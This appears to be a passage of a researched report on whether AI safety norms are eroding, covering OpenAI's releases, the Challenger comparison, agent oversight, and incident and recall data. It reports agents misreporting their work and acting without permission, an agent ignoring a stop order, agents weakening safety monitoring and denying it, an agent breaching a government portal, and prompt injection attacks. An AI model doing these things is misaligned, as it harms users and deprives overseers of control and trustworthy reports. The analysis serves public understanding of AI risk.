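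Both pauses slowed the race for capability, but they are weaker evidence about consumer products. Fortune reported that work on products for customers continued during the August pause. Altman said that safety was more important than "any company's momentum", but he also expected to ship new models soon, since the pause affected later ones (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, though only to businesses at first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the launch as part of an effort to regain the initiative from Anthropic.

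OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. But the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, so OpenAI gave up something valuable both in the consumer market and in competition with its rivals.

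The cancellation also suggests that OpenAI kept one of the promises it made after the sycophancy update. In 2025 the company admitted that it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it promised to treat such problems as reasons not to launch. Less than a year and a half later, it cancelled a major release partly because of deception. This safety norm clearly became stricter, though not only because of the sycophancy update. The summer's hacking had also given OpenAI reasons to be careful.

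OpenAI has also written down more of its practices. In September it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that something is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI wasn't claiming to meet the standard yet. By November it required a review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

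Some of this is open to doubt, because OpenAI chooses its own tests and can change its rules. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Reuters reported that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI also hasn't published how long it now tests each model, so outsiders can't tell whether the drop from months to days has been reversed.

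The clearest case of OpenAI holding back a purely consumer feature is ChatGPT's planned adult mode, which would have allowed erotic conversations. The company shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Its age checks made too many mistakes, and advisers feared that the feature could become a "suicide coach", according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). OpenAI also wanted to focus on other priorities, so the feature may have been easy to give up. Still, the company acted on those warnings before launch, which it had failed to do with the sycophancy update.

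OpenAI's stricter training rules mostly cover its strongest models. Its August monitoring requirement, for example, applies only above a certain level of capability. The Kumma bear ran on GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model, so a toy maker could use the same model today without benefiting from most of the safeguards OpenAI added in 2026.

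## Are AI agents that nobody checks becoming normal?

OpenAI's stricter 2026 rules mostly govern how its own staff train and release models. Once a company sells an AI agent, much of the everyday checking falls to the customer. The agent may ask for approval before it sends an email or deletes a file, but people who bought it to save time would rather not be interrupted.

People may stop checking AI agents merely because nothing has gone wrong so far. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying how NASA fell into a similar habit before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

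### How NASA got used to a damaged seal

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but hot gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still hold. Each joint also had a backup ring. The engineers accepted the erosion, and the shuttle kept flying.

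Later flights came back with more damage, some of it worse. Each time the engineers found an explanation, and each safe landing seemed to confirm it. By 1985, erosion had become a familiar item in flight reviews.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and rubber seals poorly when it is cold. But they couldn't prove that the joint would fail, and NASA's managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

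Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that the managers who approved the launch mostly followed the rules and sincerely thought it was safe. Years of small decisions had changed what they regarded as normal. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a definition in which people grow so used to a deviant behaviour that "they don't consider it as deviant", although outsiders do.

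Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift. One is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA, a slipping schedule gradually reversed the burden of proof, so engineers had to show a launch was unsafe to stop it. Another is false assurance from prior success, which means treating the lack of a disaster as proof of safety. A third is structural secrecy, where the way an organisation divides its work keeps a warning from the people who could act on it. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument with Thiokol's engineers.

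The last mechanism is the loss of independent oversight. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

The 24 shuttle missions that returned safely before Challenger were some evidence that the shuttle was safe, though not much, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it "logically invalid" to infer safety from past success. Even if each launch had an 11% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 6% of the time. None of the 24 had launched with joints anywhere near as cold as Challenger's, so they were even weaker evidence that a launch in freezing weather would be safe.

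### When a narrow escape makes people careless

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one.

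In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on, even though they didn't estimate lower odds of damage than other participants. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier escapes had made the same odds feel less dangerous.

A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin gave people scenarios about hurricanes and oil drilling. Participants took more precautions when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when they saw it as one that didn't happen. For example, you may decide that your house is safe if a storm leaves your street untouched, but buy insurance if it drops a tree on your neighbor's empty car.

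Owners usually don't notice when an AI agent narrowly avoids causing harm. If it ignores a malicious web page, or misreads an order but happens to buy the right thing, they see a finished task. These near misses could make people more careful only if they saw how close the agent came to causing harm.

### Prompt injection and the Atlas browser

Prompt injection is the best example of a known weakness in consumer agents. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the web page it is reading as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish commands from information. If somebody hides an instruction in a hotel review, an agent comparing hotels may follow it. The damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can only read pages may give bad advice, but one signed in to an email account could leak private messages.

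OpenAI knew about this weakness when it launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, publicly called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem". Two months later the company said it would probably never solve the problem completely, and compared it to online scams.

OpenAI released Atlas anyway, with limits. The agent couldn't download files or install browser extensions, it paused on certain sensitive sites such as banks, and people could use it without signing in to their accounts. This resembles NASA's decision to fly with a flaw it considered tolerable, but OpenAI disclosed its flaw to the public, and its limits would prevent some of the damage from a successful attack. Whether Atlas was the start of a drift depends on whether OpenAI kept such limits as its agents gained more access.

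The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who has found many prompt injection flaws, thinks the drift toward unchecked agents is well under way. He argues that companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", and eventually skip human oversight because an agent worked last time. Willison, the programmer who gave prompt injection its name, quotes this argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and shares the concern. He asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes a loss big enough to make headlines.

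Rehberger is right that a clean record is especially weak evidence when the danger comes from an attacker. Criminals may have ignored early agents because few people used them and they couldn't spend money. That could change once millions of people connect their bank cards, just as conditions changed for Challenger when it launched in cold weather. But a lack of attacks can also mean that the defences work. To show that companies have become less careful, one would need to find a check they have stopped making.

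### OpenClaw's sudden popularity

OpenClaw had few checks from the start. It is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in late 2025, and it became very popular in January 2026. It can read files and email, run programs and work unattended, depending on the access its owner gives it.

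Many owners set it up badly. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 1,000 installations visible to outsiders on January 25 and more than 21,000 six days later. Some of these still required a password, so a stranger could not necessarily enter every installation Censys found.

Owners can extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, many of them written by strangers. Estimates of how many skills are malicious have varied widely. One audit judged 49 of 2,556 skills (about 2%) likely to be malicious. Koi Security found 341 among 2,857 (12%), and Bitdefender put the share at close to a fifth.

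Timing explains part of the difference, because people kept uploading skills and the site kept removing them. The definition also matters, because an auditor may count only skills designed to steal something or also include ones that handle passwords carelessly. Copies may matter most, since Koi traced 335 of its 341 malicious skills to what looked like a single campaign. Counting that campaign as one skill lowers the total to 7 out of 2,523, or 0.3%. The 12% figure is the chance of picking a bad skill at random, while the 0.3% is closer to the share of uploaders who were attackers. Neither figure measures how many owners installed a malicious skill.

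Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, is a better example of lowered vigilance. In February 2026 her OpenClaw agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued after being told to stop. Lambert (2026) cites the incident as a warning in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*. Yue explained on X that she had come to trust the agent because it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and when the agent shortened its record of the conversation to make room, it lost her instruction to ask before acting.

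Yue had reasonably tried the agent where little could go wrong, but the trial didn't cover the condition that caused the failure. Lambert concludes that an instruction to the model is a poor safeguard, because it works only if the model retains it and follows it. A check in the software around the model would remain in place even if the model lost the instruction.

### Do experienced users stop checking?

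The best data on how people supervise agents comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on auto-approve to skip this step. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it 750 times.

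Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it stops or its user steps in. Anthropic suggests that people had changed how they supervise, with beginners approving every step and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

A less comforting interpretation is that experienced users had stopped checking individual actions, and that their interruptions don't make up for it. The most common reason for interrupting on Anthropic's list, at 32%, was to give the agent missing context or correct a technical point. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the common reasons seem to involve catching a dangerous action. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something harmful,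 such as deleting a file.

Individual users may not have changed at all. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was unusually keen and may have trusted the agent from the beginning. The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while people stepped in 39% less often per session, which looks more like justified trust than complacency.

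For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who build software and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful with an agent's requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. This is often called approval fatigue. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Another had three hours left before a deadline and planned not to read anything.

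Yet 77% said they looked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 59% ruled out email and other personal information. If they behave as they say, carelessness with trivial requests hasn't spread to serious ones. Respondents may overstate their caution, though, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third had become less careful.

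All this evidence comes from people who work with software, so it is a limited guide to everyone else. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their work, so they may lose only ten minutes if they approve a bad change. They also know better than most people what a command will do. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a holiday may have neither advantage, and can't easily take back an embarrassing email once the agent has sent it.

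### Replacing the person who clicks "allow"

Anthropic has since tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a programming task and, partway through, swapped one of the agent's requests for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, blocked the command. About 17% caught it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

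The company then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI system reviews each action and blocks any that look harmful. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tired human reviewer would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

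Anthropic was testing its own product, and these testers had nothing to lose. People would probably pay more attention if their own files were at risk. They also seem to pay attention when the question matters. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. So people may still be useful supervisors if the agent asks them less often and about bigger decisions.

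In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still described asking before every action as "a safe default". By August, Anthropic had decided that this default protected people poorly and had made auto mode standard on most of its individual and team plans. In late October, it began doing the same in most Claude apps, which people use for far more than programming.

The product no longer asks a person before each action, which weakened a formal safety norm, but actual protection may have improved. A rule that makes people click "allow" all day without reading isn't much of a safeguard, and by June a quarter of sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

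The gain could disappear if people use agents more. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and auto mode let 116 through, so auto mode was nearly eight times safer per command. If auto mode encourages people to give their agents eight times as much work of the same kind, about as many dangerous commands will get through as before. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work alone for hours.

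Such checks have also become better at stopping prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic check, 42 attempts succeeded. Anthropic chose which comparison to pay for, and a real attacker can keep adapting when an attempt fails. Even so, users have more reason to trust an agent because it resisted 720 attacks than because it has run for a few months without a known problem.

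Users may still forget why the checks were there. In July 2026, when auto mode was about four months old, Willison published a conversation in which an Anthropic employee said, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow."

### What Dots and Muse may do alone

By autumn 2026 the big consumer companies were selling agents that run almost all the time. OpenAI announced Dots in September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and works continuously in the apps its owner connects. It can book travel, schedule meetings and help with a budget, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In early December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

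The main competitor is Meta's Muse. In October Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. At that scale, an agent can fail often while nearly every user sees no problems, so a user's own experience is a poor guide to how safe the agent is. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks and that 10 million people each give it ten tasks a day. Over a year, it would take about 365,000 harmful actions, but more than 96% of users would see none.

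OpenAI's earlier product, ChatGPT agent, provides a baseline for Dots. When it launched in July 2025, it had to get its user's confirmation before any high-impact action. According to The Decoder, users had to watch while it did certain critical tasks, such as sending email, and it refused risky ones, such as bank transfers. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI admitted working directly with people's data created new risks.

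A Dot's owner can let it do more on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that owners give their Dots goals and use Custom Rules to help define what the Dots can do alone. A separate check takes place before a Dot acts. In November OpenAI added Wallet, which lets its agents make purchases for their users, as Bonk (2026) reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*.

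Since July 2025, OpenAI has moved from generally requiring its agents to ask permission towards letting each customer set their permissions. This is a change in a safety norm at one company, made while it was competing hard with Meta. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled Dots less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra rather than the delayed model. Buying shoes with a card is also less risky than an unrestricted bank transfer, partly because the customer can dispute the charge.

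OpenAI has limited the new features in other ways. It first offered Wallet to a small number of American adults who paid for its Pro plan, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a Dot can exchange text messages only with its owner, so a stranger can't text it an instruction.

Custom Rules are harder to judge. They require people to predict what an agent might do wrong, which is difficult with a product they have just bought. Consumer sites have begun to publish advice, such as Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*. An experiment described by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, gives some reason to doubt that such rules work well. Those who wrote rules in advance stopped less overreach than those who approved each action or relied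 on an automatic reviewer. The rule-writers had mostly set their rules to "ask", and they often said yes when the agent asked.

The strictest countermeasure for ordinary ChatGPT users is Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026 for people at unusually high risk of attack. It is designed to stop an attacker from getting data out even if a prompt injection succeeds. In this mode, for example, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, and some features don't work. This is sound engineering, because the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising every trick. But an agent under these restrictions couldn't do much shopping, so the people with the most to gain from Dots are among the least likely to turn on Lockdown Mode.

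### Publishing the narrow escapes

OpenAI has also been unusually open about its agents' failures. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the most embarrassing case, an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

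Days later OpenAI described two more cases, in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Publishing such cases should counteract the complacency that Dillon and Tinsley found, because it presents them as disasters that almost happened. At least one person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. The Medicare case is less reassuring about structural secrecy. If a government can wait three months to hear that an agent has broken into its systems, an ordinary customer might wait longer to hear about a smaller problem.

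We can't tell from these cases how often a Dot misbehaves, because OpenAI hasn't said how many tasks went well. They do show that an agent can get around a safeguard with no attacker involved. One interviewee had a similar experience on a much smaller scale. After the interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way.

### How well does the Challenger comparison hold?

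The comparison requires a standard, a known departure from it, and a run of good luck that makes the departure seem acceptable. OpenClaw doesn't fit because no standard for such agents existed when it spread. Programmers who switched off permission checks are a closer match, because they departed from the product's default settings, knew that agents could make mistakes, and usually got away with it.

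Barkett and colleagues suggest telling normalization from learning by looking at what came before a rule change. Relaxing a rule after new safety evidence may be learning, while relaxing it after a rival's launch looks more like normalization. Anthropic published its test of human reviewers along with its new default. That points towards learning, although the company also had a commercial reason to interrupt its customers less. OpenAI's reasons for giving Dots more freedom are harder to separate from its competition with Meta.

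Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with both explanations, and they write about AI laboratories, not people who use agents at home. The comparison with NASA also leaves out two differences that matter for consumers. NASA kept flying with the same flawed joint, whereas agents and their defences have improved each year, so some loss of vigilance is justified. NASA's engineers could also inspect the O-rings for damage after each flight, but an agent's owner usually sees only the result, such as a completed booking.

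A less famous accident, the 2014 crash of a Gulfstream business jet in Massachusetts, is a closer match. The pilots had left a lock on the flight controls, and the jet crashed on takeoff, killing all seven people on board. A routine test of the controls would have revealed the lock, but American investigators found that the same two pilots had skipped the full test before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. Schneier relays another pilot's view that this too was normalization of deviance. Skipping a tedious check that almost never finds anything can become normal even without a launch schedule or a large bureaucracy.

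The investigators knew this from a recorder on the plane. AI companies hold similar records of what their customers approve and how long they take to approve it. Anthropic has published some of these records about programmers. The same figures for Dots and Muse, broken down by how much money or private data was at stake, would show whether people who approve a shopping list without reading it still read a payment before approving it.

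## What do recalls and incident databases show?

Companies that sell AI products have the best records of how those products fail, but they publish few of them. Outsiders mostly rely on regulators' lists of recalled products and on databases of AI incidents, which several organisations compile mainly from news reports. The databases are growing fast, but recalls of household goods rarely seem to involve AI.

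### Forty recalls, and none because of AI

The CPSC announced 40 recalls between October 29 and November 19, 2026, and none was for anything an AI system said or did. CPSC's *Recall List* for those weeks includes a robot toy whose arms release dangerous magnets, a remote-controlled car with batteries that children can reach, and 5.9 million French press coffee makers whose glass can break. In February, the agency had announced a recall of talking flash-card toys for reasons unrelated to what they said. According to CPSC's *TheKiddoSpace Recalls Childrens Flashcard Talking Toys* (2026), the roughly 4,000 toys contained excessive levels of lead and phthalates, which are chemicals that soften plastic, and lacked the required protection against short circuits.

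In Europe, national authorities share warnings through the Safety Gate system. STC's *Recall Summary* (2026) describes toy alerts from January 2026, including a soft toy on a key ring whose weak seams exposed the stuffing and a toy scooter whose front wheels were the wrong size. These hazards are physical, like the American ones.

A few weeks of notices are too few to rule out AI recalls. If AI caused one recall in 20, a random set of 40 would still contain none about 13% of the time. But the AI toys with the worst publicity don't seem to have been recalled either. FoloToy withdrew the Kumma bear on its own, and Amazon stopped selling the toys that PIRG criticised.

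Recall records don't show that talking toys are harmless, because the CPSC doesn't regard what a toy says as a hazard it can act on. In January 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey asked the agency how it would protect children from AI toys. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Playtime with AI* (2026) reports that they were worried about toys that inhibit creativity, confuse children about healthy relationships or collect sensitive information while they appear to be switched off. The recall notices list no hazards like these. Connected toys also need fewer recalls because a maker can correct bad advice remotely, though not a physical defect such as a loose magnet.

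AI does lead to recalls of cars, where regulators have authority over how the product behaves on the road. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. The Chinese carmaker Nio has also had a recall involving AI software. The lack of chatbot recalls therefore probably reflects what regulators cover more than how safe chatbots are. If a regulator never recalls toys for what they say, the number of such recalls will stay at zero however much companies test.

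### What recalled medical devices suggest about thin testing

Medicine offers better evidence, because a wrong answer from a medical device is a recognised reason for a recall. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but doesn't require it to test the device on patients first. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of the devices cleared so far are for radiology, where they help doctors read scans.

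*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which led to 109 recalls. Only 27 recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards.

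Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Companies recalled only about 3.4% of AI devices in that first year, but since so many of the recalls came early, more testing before sale might have caught some of the faults.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether each manufacturer had reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on stored patient data. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

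Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster, which would fit the idea that commercial pressure leads to limited testing. There are also more mundane explanations. Public companies may sell more of each device, which gives faults more chances to come to light, and they may have larger departments for reporting them. The analysis didn't adjust for either.

The results also only partly fit the argument that small firms test least because they have few sales to spread the cost over. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones. However, the comparison excludes devices that weren't recalled, so it can't show how much each kind of company usually tests.

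A later study found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, and companies had recalled 43 of them by then. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Most of this gap disappeared when they estimated the effects of more than 30 characteristics together. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they put the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

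The later estimate may be too low. Ren and colleagues used a method that pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false alarms. They also adjusted for problems that people reported after a device went on sale. If thin testing causes these problems and they lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of the effect of thin testing. Both studies still find an effect in the same direction, but they cover largely the same devices, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

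These findings transfer only partly to toys and gadgets. The FDA lists every AI device it has cleared, with dates, so researchers can calculate what share companies recalled and how soon. Nobody has such a list of AI toys. A doctor can also recheck a scan and find that the software missed a tumour, whereas people may disagree about whether a toy's answer was suitable for a child. Part of the recall risk also has little to do with AI. In Ren's data, companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of those that were software alone.

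The two studies give some support to the idea that AI products fail more often when they are tested less, but they can't show that companies test less than they used to, because neither compares the amount of testing in different years.

### How three databases collect incidents

AI incident databases cover far more than recalls do, and anyone can search them. The three main databases differ in how they find incidents and what they count.

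| Database | What counts as an incident | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Harm or misuse involving AI, an algorithm or automation | 1,478 entries in a 2026 research dataset |
| OECD monitor | Injury, damage, disruption or a breach of rights that AI led to directly or indirectly | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026 |

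The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers who send in reports, mostly news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Human editors group the reports into incidents, so ten articles about one robot normally count as one incident.

The AIAAIC Repository covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", so it can include systems that many people wouldn't call AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) says the repository focuses particularly on transparency and accountability. Each entry has a written summary and links to the original sources.

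The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the most automated of the three. Software groups news articles that seem to be about the same event, and a language model classifies each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither.

The number of incidents recorded each year is rising. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. By the middle of the year it held 1,460, which suggests that perhaps 300 to 400 are being added a year.

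The OECD's total is larger partly because of its method. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so it can count an article published a week after an event as a second incident. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching American entries in the monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

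### Incidents involving children

The most relevant study for AI toys is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,331 publicly reported cases in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

After a pilot round, two researchers separately read each remaining report, recorded the harm and the one failure most directly connected to it, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The team measured how closely the two had agreed on a random sample of 150 incidents, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on the type of failure. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about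 failures provisional.

| Main type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deployment, organisation and governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model errors | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest group of deployment incidents (398) involved AI that violated the norms of the setting where people used it. Another 227 incidents involved breaches of rules or poor governance. Among model errors, general unreliability (128 incidents) was more common than made-up information (47).

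The moderate agreement between coders matters less for these broad totals than it might seem. The coders had most trouble telling violations of norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within one row of the table, so confusing the two doesn't change the totals.

A bigger difficulty is that the result depends on what counts as a model error. Snap's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a deployment failure because Snap had put the chatbot in an app that many minors used, but one could equally say that the model gave bad answers. By their reasoning, Kumma's sexual conversations would also be a deployment failure by its maker. This fits PIRG's finding that, among toys that may have used similar models, some makers had built much better guardrails than others.

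Most of the 1,331 incidents are unrelated to toys. About a third of all the incidents (447) involved sexualised depictions or sexual exploitation of children. In one Spanish case, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates who had not used the app themselves.

Toys appear only as examples. One told a child to do something physically dangerous, and another recorded children's voices and transmitted them without telling the parents. Amazon's Alexa, a more established household product, suggested that a ten-year-old touch a live plug with a coin. Jiao and colleagues didn't count how many incidents involved toys or record which company made or sold each product, so their data can't show whether low-value products are less safe than useful ones.

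The study is more informative about AI companions. In 146 incidents, the main failure was either that people relied too much on an AI system or that its design made it seem misleadingly human, and 49 of these incidents involved psychological harm. Jiao and colleagues discuss the death of Sewell Setzer, who had talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months, and point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. A toy maker that checks answers one at a time could miss this kind of harm. Journalists could miss it too, because a child's gradual dependence on a toy rarely makes the news.

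### What companies tell their investors

The databases rely heavily on news coverage because companies seldom report their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies do so by comparing incidents with companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about material risks, which are risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

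The researchers combined the three databases, keeping only the OECD entries in which AI had contributed to actual harm. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. In 1,901 of these, a company that provided or used the AI system had filed reports both before and after the incident. Two language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder.

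For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company didn't disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next report. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

Even these figures make the companies look better than they should, because almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI that did not explain what went wrong.

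Much of this nondisclosure is probably legal, because the SEC's rules protect investors, not people harmed by products. An incident can be terrible for one family but too small to matter to a large company's shareholders. Amazon had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72.

Disclosure has improved, however. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Warning investors about AI risks thus became more common while companies were adding AI to more products. This is also one of the easiest safety norms to follow, because companies can warn more without testing more. In 88% of the cases where a company had already disclosed the risk and kept its warning, it left the text unchanged after the incident or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

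The study provides little information about the makers of AI toys, few of which file reports with the SEC. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

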